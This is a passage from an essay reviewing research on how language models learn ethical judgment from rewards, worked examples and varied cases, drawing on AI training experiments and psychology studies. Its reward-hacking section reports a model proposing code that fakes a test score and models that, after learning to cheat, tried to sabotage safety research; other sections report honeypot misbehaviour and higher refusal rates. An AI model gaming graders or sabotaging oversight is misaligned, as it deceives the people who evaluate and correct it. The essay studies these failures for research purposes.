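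The researchers trained one model on data that was 5% these conversations and 95% OpenAI's standard reinforcement learning data. They trained a second model for just as long on the standard data alone. They compared the two on 53 tests of safety and good behaviour that other people, or other teams at OpenAI, had built separately. The model trained on the conversations did better on 44 of them, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

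A further experiment confined the special 5% to conversations about health. The resulting model did better than the standard one on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. For example, its score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40. When the researchers instead left out health and science, the model still improved on tests about health. This looks like far transfer, at least across subjects.

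Admitting that a medical study can't be found and admitting that a program doesn't work may be more alike than they seem. As part of their hypothesis, Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that both may depend on a general tendency to be honest. If good behaviour depends on a few broad tendencies, training those tendencies in one subject should improve behaviour in others. That would be very useful, but it wouldn't show whether the model can handle a case that requires it to identify an unfamiliar moral consideration.

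In the most informative control, the grader scored the same conversations for general helpfulness and following instructions, and the model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests. With the original rewards, it improved significantly on seven. The benefit of practising on hard cases therefore depended on what the grader rewarded. Similarly, in Anthropic's experiments with example responses, advice about dilemmas did little good until it was rewritten in a final step to fit the constitution.

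The model also became more cautious. It refused 23.9% of requests in the safety tests, compared with 13.2% for the standard model, and 2.7% of everyday requests, compared with 1.5%. But refusals don't explain most of the improvement. Counting only prompts that neither model refused, the specially trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

The model improved on tests drawn from real use as well as on artificial tests, which a model might recognise. Sixteen of the 53 tests used data from real use of OpenAI's products, and the model did better on 14 of them. The average gain on these sixteen was 3.6 points, which is noticeably smaller. Recognising tests may have contributed to the larger figure, or these sixteen tests may simply measure different things.

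The specially trained model's good behaviour also held up better under pressure. Instructions to play a careless medical adviser lowered its average score on five health tests from 0.46 to 0.34, compared with a drop from 0.40 to 0.14 for the standard model. In another experiment, fine-tuning on bad medical advice did less damage to the specially trained model's behaviour outside medicine. But the comparison model in that experiment hadn't yet had reinforcement learning, so the protection might come from reinforcement learning in general.

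This is strong evidence that rewards can improve behaviour well beyond the training cases. We can learn little from it about whether rewards work better than worked examples, because the standard model was also trained with rewards, through ordinary reinforcement learning, and nobody fine-tuned a third model on good responses to the same conversations. The conversations in which the assistant advises a user on a problem closely resemble Anthropic's difficult-advice data, so either company could fairly easily run a direct comparison.

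OpenAI's method also includes elements of the other two positions. Each conversation came with written criteria, so somebody had to state what good judgment required in that case before the model could practise it. One criterion for the warehouse conversation, which calls for the lowest-risk workable plan, is close to a reason, although the model receives only the score.

### Training a model to follow a moral theory

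In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) used rewards to teach moral reasoning more directly. They started with 680 dilemmas that human annotators had disagreed about, each with two possible actions. Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned through every dilemma under three moral theories and picked the action each theory favoured. Utilitarianism is concerned with getting the best outcome, deontology with duties and prohibitions, and virtue ethics with what the choice would show about a person's character. In one dilemma, a soldier finds a wounded enemy who will soon be able to fight again. In the dataset, the utilitarian answer is to kill him, and the answer under the other two theories is to spare him.

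An and Du kept 171 dilemmas on which the theories led to different choices. They used 119 for training and 50 for testing. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model to teach it the format, then trained a separate copy for each theory with GRPO, using groups of four responses. A response earned 3 points for choosing the action that followed from its theory, lost 1 for choosing the other, and lost 3 if its choice was unclear. It also earned 0.3 points for each word it used from a list associated with the theory, up to 2 points in total.

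Although the test prompts didn't mention any theory, the copy trained on utilitarian rewards shifted towards utilitarian choices on the 50 new dilemmas, and its score rose from 0.207 to 0.964. The copy trained on deontology improved its score for that theory from 0.207 to 0.657, but the score fell with more training. Training on virtue ethics produced no improvement. An and Du think this is because the model already leaned that way, with a score of 0.586 before training.

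The formula behind these scores compares the three theories and makes their scores add up to 1, in a way that can turn modest differences in behaviour into large differences in score. So the scores are not percentages of decisions. An and Du also reported each copy's best result during training, measured on the test dilemmas themselves, which makes the results look somewhat better than they would on new dilemmas.

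The experiment shows that training a small model with rewards on about a hundred cases can change how it decides new cases of the same kind. This is near transfer, since the new dilemmas came from the same collection and had the same two-choice format. An and Du had Claude's reasoning for every case and could have fine-tuned a copy of the small model on it for comparison, but they report no such test.

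The points for keywords are also a problem, because when all four responses in a group choose the same action, right or wrong, the model learns only to use more of the theory's vocabulary. The responses all get the same points for the choice, so any remaining differences in reward come from the keywords. An and Du note that 2 points for vocabulary can't make up for choosing the wrong action, since the right action is worth 4 points more, but this matters only when the responses in a group choose different actions.

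### Does fine-tuning only memorise?

Supporters of rewards often cite the slogan in the title of *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025). SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning and RL for reinforcement learning. The researchers trained a Llama model on two tasks and then changed the rules. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to give directions such as "north" and then had to use directions such as "left". In both cases the prompt stated the new rule.

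Both methods started from the same lightly fine-tuned model and used equal amounts of computing. In the text versions of the tasks, success in the card game under the new rule rose from 11.5% to 15.0% with rewards and fell to 3.4% with further fine-tuning. In navigation, the share of correct steps rose from 80.8% to 91.8% with rewards and fell to 1.3% with further fine-tuning. The model given further fine-tuning had apparently learned to output "north" regardless of the prompt's instructions.

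The gain from rewards in the card game was small, and it depended on letting the model revise its answers after a program had checked them. Success under the new rule rose by about 6 points with ten rounds of checking, but by only about half a point with one. Rewards failed completely when Chu and colleagues skipped the initial fine-tuning, because the model's output rambled and never included an answer that the program could score. When they fine-tuned the model for too long first, rewards couldn't restore its lost performance.

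Lin and colleagues repeated the card game and added Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They also found that ordinary fine-tuning failed when the instructions changed, because the model ignored them. In one test, the prompt told the model to use new names for its moves, but the scoring still accepted only the old names. The fine-tuned model scored nearly as well as it had on the original task, so it could still solve the puzzles but was using the old names. The instructions had been identical in every training example, so they had never helped the model predict an answer.

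The remedy was to change the names of the moves from one training example to the next. This made the model read the instructions, but it didn't help with harder puzzles. For those, the researchers added written reasoning to the demonstrations. The results for one Qwen model on Sokoban were:

| Training | Original puzzles | Moves renamed with random symbols | Two boxes | Two boxes, larger grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
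| Answers only, same instructions | 98% | 0% | 35% | 19% |
| Answers only, varied instructions | 91% | 84% | 33% | 9% |
| Reasoning, same instructions | 100% | 22% | 57% | 28% |
| Reasoning, varied instructions | 100% | 100% | 58% | 40% |
| Rewards, after brief fine-tuning | 90% | 55% | 36% | 10% |

Fine-tuning on varied examples with reasoning beat training with rewards in every column. It also did better on nearly every test in the card game, although a second model, from the Llama family, did better with rewards when the game used five cards. The slogan is therefore wrong as a general claim about fine-tuning. Chu and colleagues trained their model on thousands of examples that all stated the same rule, and their result reflects that fault in the examples.

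These results support using reasoned demonstrations, but they don't make rewards unnecessary. The reasoning in the demonstrations came from a larger Qwen model that Lin and colleagues had first trained on each game with reinforcement learning, keeping only the correct responses. Fine-tuning therefore passed on solutions that had been found using rewards. The comparison may also understate the benefit of rewards, since the Llama model trained with them solved only 43% of even the original Sokoban puzzles, which suggests that its training hadn't gone well.

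Later work mostly suggests that how well fine-tuning generalises depends on the training data and on how long training lasts. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found that fine-tuning on long, verified reasoning improved models in other subjects too, but that performance in those subjects could get worse before it got better. Researchers who stop training early may therefore conclude that fine-tuning doesn't generalise. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, compared fine-tuning on reasoning written by two models. The set that was easier to imitate, as measured by the training loss, led to worse results on new problems. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) still finds an advantage for rewards in models that process images, and tries to close the gap by choosing the fine-tuning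 data more carefully.

Ren and colleagues also report that safety got worse as reasoning improved, which is a reason not to apply the dispute to ethics too quickly. A program can check the answers to card games and box puzzles, but a model that gets better at finding those answers in new settings may not have become better at deciding whose consent matters.

### Learning to please the grader

The main objection to teaching judgment with rewards is that judgment is hard to grade reliably. In Sokoban, a program can check whether each box is on its target. In the login case, the grader is usually another model, and training also reinforces responses that score well only because that model made a mistake. Researchers call this reward hacking.

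In one example from OpenAI's study, a user wanted to improve a program that detects abusive comments and said the tests required only a high accuracy score. The model with standard training suggested changing the code to report a high score without training or testing anything. A grader that checked only the score would have given this suggestion full marks.

Graders of ethical judgment have subtler weaknesses. If a grader rewards responses that acknowledge uncertainty, a model can add a sentence about uncertainty to every response. If it gives points for mentioning Ines's manager, the model can mention the manager and then use the password anyway. An and Du's keyword list is an extreme case, since a model can earn those points without reasoning at all. Anthropic suspected that its own reward model scored honeypot situations inaccurately, and a model trained against such a grader would have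 many chances to learn where the grader is wrong.

The damage may also extend to other behavior. Jagadeesh and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which models that knew about reward hacking went through reinforcement learning on tasks where they could cheat. The models learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training they began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety research.

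Jagadeesh and colleagues accept that rewards can be dangerous but argue that the same power can be useful. A model that explores can find good ways of handling a case that no demonstration contained, and rewards can reinforce those as easily as they reinforce cheating. As evidence, they report that the specially trained model cheated less on outside tests. Those tests had their own graders, and some of the health tests used criteria written by doctors. A model that had only learned the quirks of one grader should not have improved on so many others.

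This reply is good but incomplete. Several graders can share a weakness, especially if they are language models with similar training. For example, they might all score careful-sounding prose too highly. The special conversations also made up only 5% of the training data. A grader's flaws may do little harm at that level but much more if a developer relies on the grader heavily, because the model then has more chances to learn to exploit them.

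Supporters of rewards can also point out that demonstrations need grading too. Somebody has to decide which responses are good enough to copy, and at Anthropic a model did much of the filtering and rewriting. But a mistake in a demonstration affects the model only through the examples that contain it. In reinforcement learning, the model keeps producing new responses, and if one exploits a mistake in the grader, training will make such responses more common.

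## Surface features and transfer to new cases

A learner can get every training example right and still learn the wrong lesson, as an assistant would if it thought the login request was about passwords. To find out which lesson it learned, researchers have to test it on new cases where the right and wrong lessons lead to different answers. Psychologists have tested students this way for more than forty years, and in 2026 researchers ran a close equivalent on language models.

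### What beginners notice

In 1981, the psychologists Michelene Chi, Paul Feltovich and Robert Glaser asked eight doctoral students in physics and eight undergraduates who had just taken a mechanics course to sort 24 textbook problems by how they would solve them. The undergraduates tended to put problems about springs in one pile and problems about inclined planes in another. The doctoral students sorted by physical law, so a spring problem and an inclined plane problem could go in the same pile under conservation of energy.

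The undergraduates had studied the same laws, but they mostly lacked the habit of seeing which law a problem called for, so they relied on surface features instead. Because the two groups differed by years of training, the experiment can't show how a beginner acquires that habit.

In 1983, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak studied transfer using a puzzle about a doctor who has to destroy a tumour with rays, when any ray strong enough to do so would also destroy the healthy tissue in its path. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. About one person in ten finds it without help. Some people first read a story about a general who can't send his whole army down one mined road, so he sends small groups down several roads to arrive together. About three in ten of those readers solved the puzzle, and about three-quarters did once they got a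 hint that the story might help. Many could use the story but hadn't noticed it was relevant.

Stating the general principle alongside the one story made little difference. Transfer improved when people read two stories with the same structure and described what the stories had in common, and those who described it well were much more likely to solve the puzzle. Stating the principle helped when people had read two stories. For a developer, this suggests that giving a reason with one kind of case may help little until the model sees the same reason applied in a different setting.

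### Varied examples

Two stories provide only a little variety. In 1994, Fred Paas and Jeroen van Merriënboer tested the effect of more variety in geometry practice. Students either studied worked examples or solved problems, and within each group some had varied practice and others had fairly uniform practice. Variety improved transfer for the students who studied examples, but not for those who solved problems. The usual explanation is that varied practice is demanding, and only students who don't have to search for solutions have enough working memory left to compare problems. Models in training don't have that limit, so developers have less reason to restrict variety.

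In *Learning to avoid biased reasoning*, Van Peppen, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2021) tried the same combination on tasks closer to judgment, where a wrong answer is tempting because it seems plausible. In one example, people judge whether "cigarettes are healthy" follows from "everything you can smoke is healthy" and "you can smoke cigarettes." It does, but many people say no because the conclusion is false. Other tasks test whether people ignore background statistics, or judge two events together more likely than one alone.

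In two experiments, 85 students in a laboratory and 117 in classrooms heard an explanation of these mistakes and then practised. Half the groups studied worked examples and half solved problems with little help. Some practised one type of task at a time, while others had the types mixed together, which is supposed to draw attention to the differences between them. Mixing the types didn't help in either experiment. Worked examples helped beginners more than solving problems did, but only on the types of task they had practised.

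The laboratory result may slightly overstate the benefit of worked examples. The researchers excluded 19 of the 104 students who attended both sessions, mostly under a rule against skimming the practice material, and more of the excluded students came from the worked-example groups. The students who remained in those groups may therefore have been unusually diligent.

### Why the skill doesn't travel

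A later classroom experiment tested practised and new types of task separately. After a short lesson, 170 students practised in one of four ways: studying correct examples, studying faulty ones, comparing the two, or solving problems. Their average score on the practised types of task rose from 27% to 50%, and was slightly higher three weeks later. The kind of practice made no difference, perhaps because the lesson itself had included two worked examples. It also made no difference on types of task they hadn't practised, where a subgroup of 82 students scored only about 19% after three weeks. That part of the test had just four usable questions, so it could easily have missed a small benefit.

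*Identifying obstacles to transfer of critical thinking skills* (2021) examines where transfer breaks down. To transfer a lesson, a student has to recognise that it is relevant, recall it, and apply it to the new material. In two experiments, with 196 and 104 students, everyone learned to judge arguments of the form "if p then q". They then took a test that included a well-known puzzle with the same logic. In its classic version, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and people have to choose which cards to turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The correct choice is A and 7, because an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, but most people choose A and 4.

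Some students got no help with the new problems. Others got a hint that the lesson was relevant, either alone, with a request to write down what they remembered, or with a summary of the rules. The hint should have helped if students had merely failed to see the connection, as it did with the tumour puzzle, and the summary should have helped if they had forgotten the rules. Neither made a significant difference. All the groups improved a little on the card puzzle. The researchers conclude that the main difficulty is applying the rules, though they also found some signs of poor recall.

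The difference from the tumour puzzle makes sense. Once someone thinks of the general's army, it is fairly obvious that the rays correspond to the soldiers. It is much less obvious what "not q" corresponds to on a table of cards. Ethical cases can be hard in either way. An assistant may not notice that a stalled software job raises a question of consent, or it may notice but not know what would count as consent there.

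### A charter and a cheaper crew

Baines and colleagues set up an artificial version of the problem for language models. In an invented world, an AI clerk assigns trading runs to ships' crews. The clerk could either follow a charter or maximise profit by choosing the cheapest crew. The charter, which never mentions money, rules out crews that lack the skill or speciality for a run or have already completed three runs that week. It then gives priority to the remaining crew with the fewest runs that year, with three further tie-breakers.

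The researchers could adjust the prices so that both principles led to the same crew. In one example, a run of difficulty 4 needs three sailors for five days. Of the five crews available, only Kest has enough skill. Kest also charges the least, at 405 coins compared with 510 for the next cheapest crew. The model's reply is only the run number and the name Kest, so the example is a bare demonstration.

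The main experiments used GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters. One copy was trained on 190 million tokens of synthetic documents about clerks who follow the charter, a second on documents about clerks who maximise profit, and a third on unrelated text. All three were then trained as general assistants and fine-tuned on 8,192 ambiguous assignments like the one above. The test used new runs on which the charter's choice wasn't the cheapest, costing about 1.5 times as much on average.

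The copy that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the copy that had read about profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The third copy followed the charter 37% of the time. As in the cheese experiment, the documents determined what the model learned from ambiguous examples.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with runs on which the two principles disagreed and the clerk chose the cheapest crew. The copy trained on the charter now followed it only 13% of the time. Even a billion tokens of documents raised that figure only to 17%.

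Bayes' rule makes this apparent overreaction to a few bad examples less surprising. The other 98% of the examples fit both principles equally well, so only the 164 replacements affect the odds. Suppose a clerk who follows the charter would choose the cheapest crew by mistake one time in ten, and a clerk who seeks profit would choose it nine times in ten. Each replacement then multiplies the odds in favour of profit by nine, and three of them multiply the odds by 729. A careful person who saw these records might also conclude that the clerk cares about money, whatever is written in the company's documents.

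The same reasoning suggests that a few well-chosen examples should work just as strongly in the charter's favour. The researchers tested this too, and the results seem to me at least as important as the headline. The table shows how often three models followed the charter when it conflicted with profit:

| Training | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GLM-4.5-Air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous examples only | 22% | 43% | 37% |
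| Charter documents, ambiguous examples | 65% | 75% | 90% |
| No charter documents, 2% of examples favour the charter | 65% | 85% | 77% |
| Charter documents, 2% of examples favour the charter | 88% | 91% | 92% |
| Charter documents, 2% of examples favour profit | 9% | 5% | 13% |

The smallest model trained on 50 million tokens of charter documents, and the others trained on 190 million. For the two Gemma models, 164 decisive examples worked at least as well as all those documents, while for GLM they worked somewhat less well. So the way to teach a principle with the least data may be to include cases where it and its most likely rival lead to different answers.

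The effect wasn't perfectly symmetrical. When 2% of the examples favoured the charter, the GLM copy trained on profit documents still chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time and the charter's crew 38% of the time. That is a large shift, but not the reversal the paper describes. Nearly all these figures come from a single training run, so small differences between them mean little.

### Endorsing the charter and ignoring it

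A developer who only interviewed the two GLM copies would have missed the change and judged them equally principled. Baines and colleagues quizzed the copy that chose the charter 90% of the time and the one that chose it 13% of the time. Both were about equally accurate on its clauses and could list them when asked how they would pick a crew. They also gave similar answers to general questions that set rules against profit, such as whether to give an order to a cheaper supplier when a fairness policy puts another supplier next.

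Changing the prices revealed the difference. The copy trained only on ambiguous examples kept choosing the charter's crew as that crew became more expensive. After the 2% change, the model chose that crew much less often as its price rose. The charter still influenced its choices, but the model would accept only a much smaller price increase to follow it.

Reminders also helped little. During the test, the researchers told one of the Gemma models to act as an AI dispatcher or to follow the charter. Neither instruction made a significant difference, although putting the charter's full text in the prompt did. The comparison with the students in the card experiment is inexact, because even a summary of the rules didn't help them. But in both cases the learner had the relevant knowledge, and a reminder wasn't enough to get the learner to use it.

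Training with rewards made the gap between knowledge and action easier to see. The researchers trained a newer Gemma model on the charter documents, then rewarded correct answers to ambiguous runs instead of fine-tuning on them. Without thinking first, it followed the charter only about 8 percentage points more often than a model not trained on the documents. When it could think first, its reasoning often considered the charter, sometimes quoting phrases found only in the documents, but it then chose the cheapest crew anyway. The researchers don't know whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was disregarding them. Like a bare demonstration, a reward for the right answer to an ambiguous case gives a model no reason to prefer one principle over the other.

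### Rules that nobody demonstrated

Developers can't demonstrate every behaviour they want, so they hope that a model trained on examples of some principles will follow the others too. Baines and colleagues tested this with seven of the charter's rules. The documents covered all seven, but the fine-tuning examples depended on only five. The other two were the limit of three runs a week and a tie-breaker that favours crews with more deferrals. This time every example clearly favoured the charter.

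Models followed the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly, whether or not they had read the documents. On the two rules that were not demonstrated, the documents raised GLM's score from 19% to 53% and the larger Gemma model's from 26% to 37%. These gains show real transfer, but even the best score is too low for a safety rule, since the model follows it only about half the time.

Even those gains depended partly on worked cases, which appeared in about half the documents. One such document is a company memo about four crews that tie on runs this year and on days since their last run. A staff member has given the run to the crew with the lowest registry number. The memo explains that deferrals come before registry numbers, so the run belongs to the crew with the most deferrals. When the researchers replaced the documents with worked cases on the two undemonstrated rules with an equal amount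 of general description, the gains shrank in both models.

They also removed worked cases for all the rules in an experiment on the smaller Gemma model, this time with ambiguous fine-tuning examples. The model followed the charter 22% of the time without charter documents, 37% with general descriptions and 65% with the usual mixture of descriptions and worked cases. This is some of the most direct evidence that worked examples help a model apply a principle, and the examples were in documents rather than conversations. The true benefit may be larger, since a published sample of the general descriptions includes a brief invented case.

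In a second setting, fine-tuning models on examples of some programming rules made them use other rules less. The researchers invented "Python 4", a version of Python with odd rules, and trained models on documents about it. They then fine-tuned the models on about a thousand examples, mostly programs that used four of the rules and never used four others. GLM's use of the demonstrated rules rose from 76% to 91% in tests designed to require them, but its use of the undemonstrated rules fell from 75% to 50%. In the smallest model, use of the undemonstrated rules fell from 48% to 9%.

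This may be because the models learned from what the examples left out. Nothing in the programs contradicted the other four rules, but training on programs that never use a feature may make a model less likely to use it. Similarly, if the assistant in a set of ethical demonstrations never asks to see a record of someone's consent, a model trained on them may learn not to ask, even when the model spec recommends asking.

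### How far to trust the ship results

Assigning crews is very different from making ethical judgments. The charter is a list of bureaucratic tests, and the models had only light training as assistants. A company's safety data probably contains more examples that favour the intended principle, so a stray 2% would probably have less influence.

A test closer to real safety training gave a milder result. Baines and colleagues repeated the honeypot experiments of Li and colleagues on Qwen2.5-32B, replacing some of the good examples with responses that violated the spec. With none replaced, the model misbehaved in 6% of runs if it had trained on the spec documents and in 44% if it hadn't. With 2% replaced, the figures rose to 31% and 65%, so the documents still protected the model, but much less well. With 20% replaced, even the model trained on the documents misbehaved in 67% of runs, about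 as often as the original model.

In this experiment, the good examples, which made up the other 98%, included written reasoning that supported the spec. That could explain why the documents held up better, but the models, principles and tests also differed.

The fine-tuning replies in the ship experiments gave no real reasons, so the experiments leave open the most important question for worked examples, which is whether reasons help a model learn the intended principle from ambiguous cases. In theory, a reason can make an ambiguous case decisive. A clerk who follows the charter would write "Kest, because no other crew has the skill for this run", but a clerk who seeks profit wouldn't. The closest test added phrases such as "sign-off complete under the Charter" to the replies, and this had no strong effect on a Gemma model. That result is discouraging, but it is weak evidence about reasons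 because a stock phrase doesn't explain why Kest was the right choice.

### Tools that nobody uses

A surface feature can also be something that nearly all the training cases share. The Claude 4 models' safety training, for example, was nearly all in an ordinary chat format, which may have taught the models to be careful only in chat. To test a simple remedy, Kutasov and colleagues started with reinforcement learning tasks in which a user makes a harmful request or tries to trick the model into helping. Most of the tasks had a short system prompt or none.

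The researchers left the user's message unchanged but added descriptions of tools the model could call, along with longer and more varied system prompts, some of which described circumstances in which helping would supposedly be acceptable. The tools were never useful for the request, and a human was always present in the conversation. Even so, when the researchers mixed these tasks with the original ones, the model improved faster on honeypot tests, in which it works alone.

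The article calls the gain "small but significant" when reporting the results, although its introduction says the method substantially reduced misbehaviour. The smaller claim is safer. The researchers also changed the tools and the system prompts together, so the benefit may have come from the prompts, which made some requests harder to judge. Still, the result fits Lin and colleagues' finding that models in puzzle games ignored their instructions until the instructions varied.

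It also suggests that adding irrelevant tools to ordinary requests could take less work than writing thousands of honeypots. This makes the presence of tools a poor guide to whether the usual standards apply, without teaching the model what to do in any particular scenario. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on honeypots and still misbehaved more than later models in situations far from its training cases.

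### Do models judge by resemblance?

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*, argue that models learn moral judgments largely by resemblance. They used two collections of everyday situations that people had labelled with the value at stake, a rule of thumb and a verdict. In one situation, someone reminds a coworker who crashed into their car to pay for the repair. The value is fairness, the rule is that people should pay for damage they cause, and the verdict is "You should."

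Situations that involve the same value can look nothing alike. The labels class both kicking a child out of his own birthday party and hiding a marijuana habit from one's mother as offences against authority. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to identify the value, and compared this with training it to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Its accuracy on new reviews approached 100% as the number of training examples rose to 210,000. More examples made little or no difference to its accuracy on new moral situations.

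They then fine-tuned two larger models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, to write rules of thumb and verdicts. Mistral's verdicts matched the human ones better when it named the value first. A score for words shared with the human verdicts rose from 0.23 to 0.46 on one collection and from 0.07 to 0.31 on the other. Writing the rule of thumb first helped just as much on the first collection but not at all on the second. So an intermediate step can improve a judgment, but a fuller explanation isn't always better than a one-word label.

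To see what the models relied on, Liu and colleagues compared each new case with a sample of the training cases. They ranked the sample by how closely the model's internal activity on each training case matched its activity on the new one, giving more weight to cases the model had learned well. If a model judges by resemblance, it should assign higher probability to the answers from the most similar training cases when it responds to the new case. This was true for between 91% and almost 100% of new cases, depending on the model and the task.

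This is weaker evidence of superficial learning than it sounds, because a model that understood consent perfectly might also represent all cases about consent as similar and give the same result. The researchers partly address this by checking whether the most similar training cases involved the same value as the new one. Naming the value first mostly didn't make such matches more common, which supports their view. But even for film reviews, which models classify well, only about half of the most similar cases had the same label, so the measure doesn't separate good learning from bad very clearly.

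The models are also old and small by current standards. Later systems may represent moral situations much more abstractly, and the honeypot results show that training on advice can change how a model acts in a very different format. I think the study is a reason to test whether models depend on resemblance to their training examples, but it doesn't prove that they must.

### An example set for the login case

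The login request and its twin are the same kind of pair as the conflicting ship assignments, because refusing whenever someone pastes a password gives the right answer to one and the wrong answer to the other. A developer could build a training set entirely from such pairs. Here are four, in which an assistant has to decide whether to act in someone else's name:

| Details that both cases share | The assistant should act | The assistant should hold off |
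|---|---|---|
| A compliance report is due at midnight, Ines is away, and the user pastes her login | Her delegation form covers this report | Her delegation form covers a different report |
| It is a quiet morning, and the assistant can approve expense claims in a manager's name without a password | The expenses system shows that the manager agreed to this claim | The user says that the manager agreed, but the system has no record of it |
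| A software release needs a colleague's digital signature, and the log shows both her permission and a temporary ban on using it | The ban ended yesterday | The permission ended yesterday |
| A charity's letter to donors is ready, and the director has emailed "Send it as it is" | She was replying to this draft | She was replying to an earlier draft, which has since changed |

Within each row, everything in the left-hand column appears once with each answer, so a model can predict what to do only from the facts about consent, not from the late hour, the deadline or the password.

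The rows also guard against cruder ways of judging consent. Both cases in the first row mention a form, so that a model doesn't learn to act whenever a conversation mentions one. The third row is meant to keep it from learning that words like "ended" mean it should hold off. In the last row, the director's words are identical in both cases, so the model has to work out what she was agreeing to.

Each example would also state the deciding fact and why it matters. For the changed letter, the assistant might write: "The director approved Monday's draft, but the second paragraph now promises donors a refund. If I sent the letter, donors would think she had agreed to that. I've emailed her the new paragraph and will send the letter once she approves it." The reply to the other case should be just as specific, so that the model doesn't learn to explain itself only when it declines.

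Eight cases are enough to show the pattern but not to train a model. In the ship experiments, 164 decisive examples had a large effect, but all of them involved one narrow task. A set about consent would need many more settings and several kinds of permission.

### A test of whether it worked

To find out what the pairs and the reasons each contribute, a developer could train four copies of a model on equal amounts of data. The first would see pairs with reasons, the second pairs without reasons, the third unpaired refusals with reasons, and the fourth unpaired refusals without reasons. All four should then be tested on new pairs of cases. Some could resemble the training cases, such as a request to sign a delivery note for an absent colleague. Others should differ greatly from them, such as the stalled software job with an administrator's password in a file. In one version of that job, the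 company's written procedure allows the assistant to use the password for this kind of repair. In the other, the procedure covers a different system.

The developer should give credit only when the model gets both cases in a pair right. A model that always refused would get half the individual cases right but none of the pairs, and one that guessed at random would get about a quarter of the pairs. Reporting the two kinds of error separately would still be worthwhile, because using a password without permission is usually worse than asking an unnecessary question.

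The ship and Python experiments suggest that the test should also record what the model does in a simulated filing system, since two models can praise a charter equally but follow it very differently. It should also check how the model reached the result. Models often solved Python 4 problems by working around the rule under test, and an assistant might leave a report unsent because it couldn't find the right button rather than out of respect for consent. Raising the penalty for a late report without changing the facts about consent would show whether the model still holds back when the consequences of doing so are worse.

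The training examples should leave out at least one kind of permission, such as spoken consent in a call transcript. If the model fails on that kind, the developer can put the principle in the prompt and try again. Success would then mean that the model can apply the principle but that training hadn't made it do so by default. Another failure would point to a problem like the students' difficulty with the cards, where having the rule at hand didn't help.

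Finally, the developer could repeat the training with 2% of the examples changed so that the assistant uses a login without consent and meets the deadline. If written reasons make the intended principle clearer, the scores of copies trained with reasons should drop less than those of copies trained without them. If copies trained on the pairs alone do equally well, both here and on the software job, they are learning the principle from the contrast between cases, and the reasons add little.

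## Whether the learner must produce the explanation

A reasoned demonstration gives the learner the explanation. A student reads why the second fraction has a denominator of four, and a model trains on an account of why Ines's approval matters. Many psychologists think students learn more if they work out such reasons themselves. Much of the research behind that view goes back to a study of eight people reading a physics textbook.

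### What good students do with an example

*Self-Explanations* (1989), by Chi, Bassok and colleagues, describes how these eight students learned mechanics. None had taken physics at college. They studied the background chapters until they could answer questions on them, then talked aloud while working through three examples. In one example, a block hangs from strings that meet at a knot, and the book tells the reader to treat the knot as "the body" without saying why. Afterwards the students attempted 12 problems modelled on the examples and seven harder ones from the end of the chapter.

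The researchers then compared the four most successful students, who averaged 82% on the problems, with the other four, who averaged 46%. While studying, the better students had made 15 or 16 comments about the physics of each example, and the weaker ones three or four. After reading that the knot stays at rest, one of the better students worked out that the forces on it must cancel. The better students drew on Newton's laws in this way in about a third of their comments. The weaker students almost never did, and about a third of their comments just described the diagram.

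The researchers formed the groups from the test results, so the groups would differ in anything that helps a person solve physics problems. We therefore can't conclude that explaining the examples made the better students better. Both groups had stated Newton's laws equally completely before they saw the examples, so the better students probably didn't just know the laws better. But they may have been more able or more interested, and it is easier to explain a step if you already understand it. The better students also spent 13 minutes on each example, compared with about seven for the others.

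To find out whether explaining causes learning, researchers have to decide which students explain. In *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding*, Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues (1994) asked 14 eighth-graders to explain each sentence of a passage about the circulation of the blood, while ten others read the passage twice. The students who explained learned more, which is better evidence than the physics study offers. However, they also took about an hour longer, nearly twice as long as the others, although the second reading was meant to make the study times roughly equal.

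### Prompts to explain, across many experiments

Bisra (2020), in *Inducing self-explanation*, points out that difference in time. The thesis includes a meta-analysis, which Bisra and colleagues had published in 2018, of 69 comparisons with 5,917 learners. In each, researchers asked one group to explain the material to themselves and didn't ask the other. The groups that explained did better by 0.55 standard deviations on average. Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023), a summary for teachers, lists the averages for different kinds of study:

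| Comparisons included | Average benefit of prompts (g) | Number |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 69 |
| Students were studying worked examples | 0.36 | 8 |
| The other group got no extra explanation | 0.67 | 41 |
| The other group got a ready-made explanation | 0.35 | 6 |
| Prompted students took longer | 0.72 | 16 |
| Both groups took equally long | 0.41 | 5 |

The fourth row is the most relevant to reasoned demonstrations. Students who produced an explanation did better than students who received one, but their advantage was only about half as large as in the studies where the other group got no explanation. This suggests that students can get a good part of the benefit by reading an explanation. The inference is rough because the two averages come from different experiments, and one average includes only six experiments.

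In *A comparison of self-explanation to instructional explanation*, Hausmann and VanLehn tried to separate the effect of producing an explanation from the effect of being given one. They gave 104 physics students at the US Naval Academy worked examples about electric fields. Half the students saw a justification for every step, and the other half saw justifications for only some steps. Within each half, some students had to explain each step and the others had to paraphrase it.

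In the preliminary results, students who explained made fewer errors and asked for less help on the practice problems than students who reworded the complete examples, and they did so again in a later unit on magnetic fields. The complete examples included every reason, so this suggests that seeing the reasons was not enough. On a similar exam problem a week later, the differences were not reliable.

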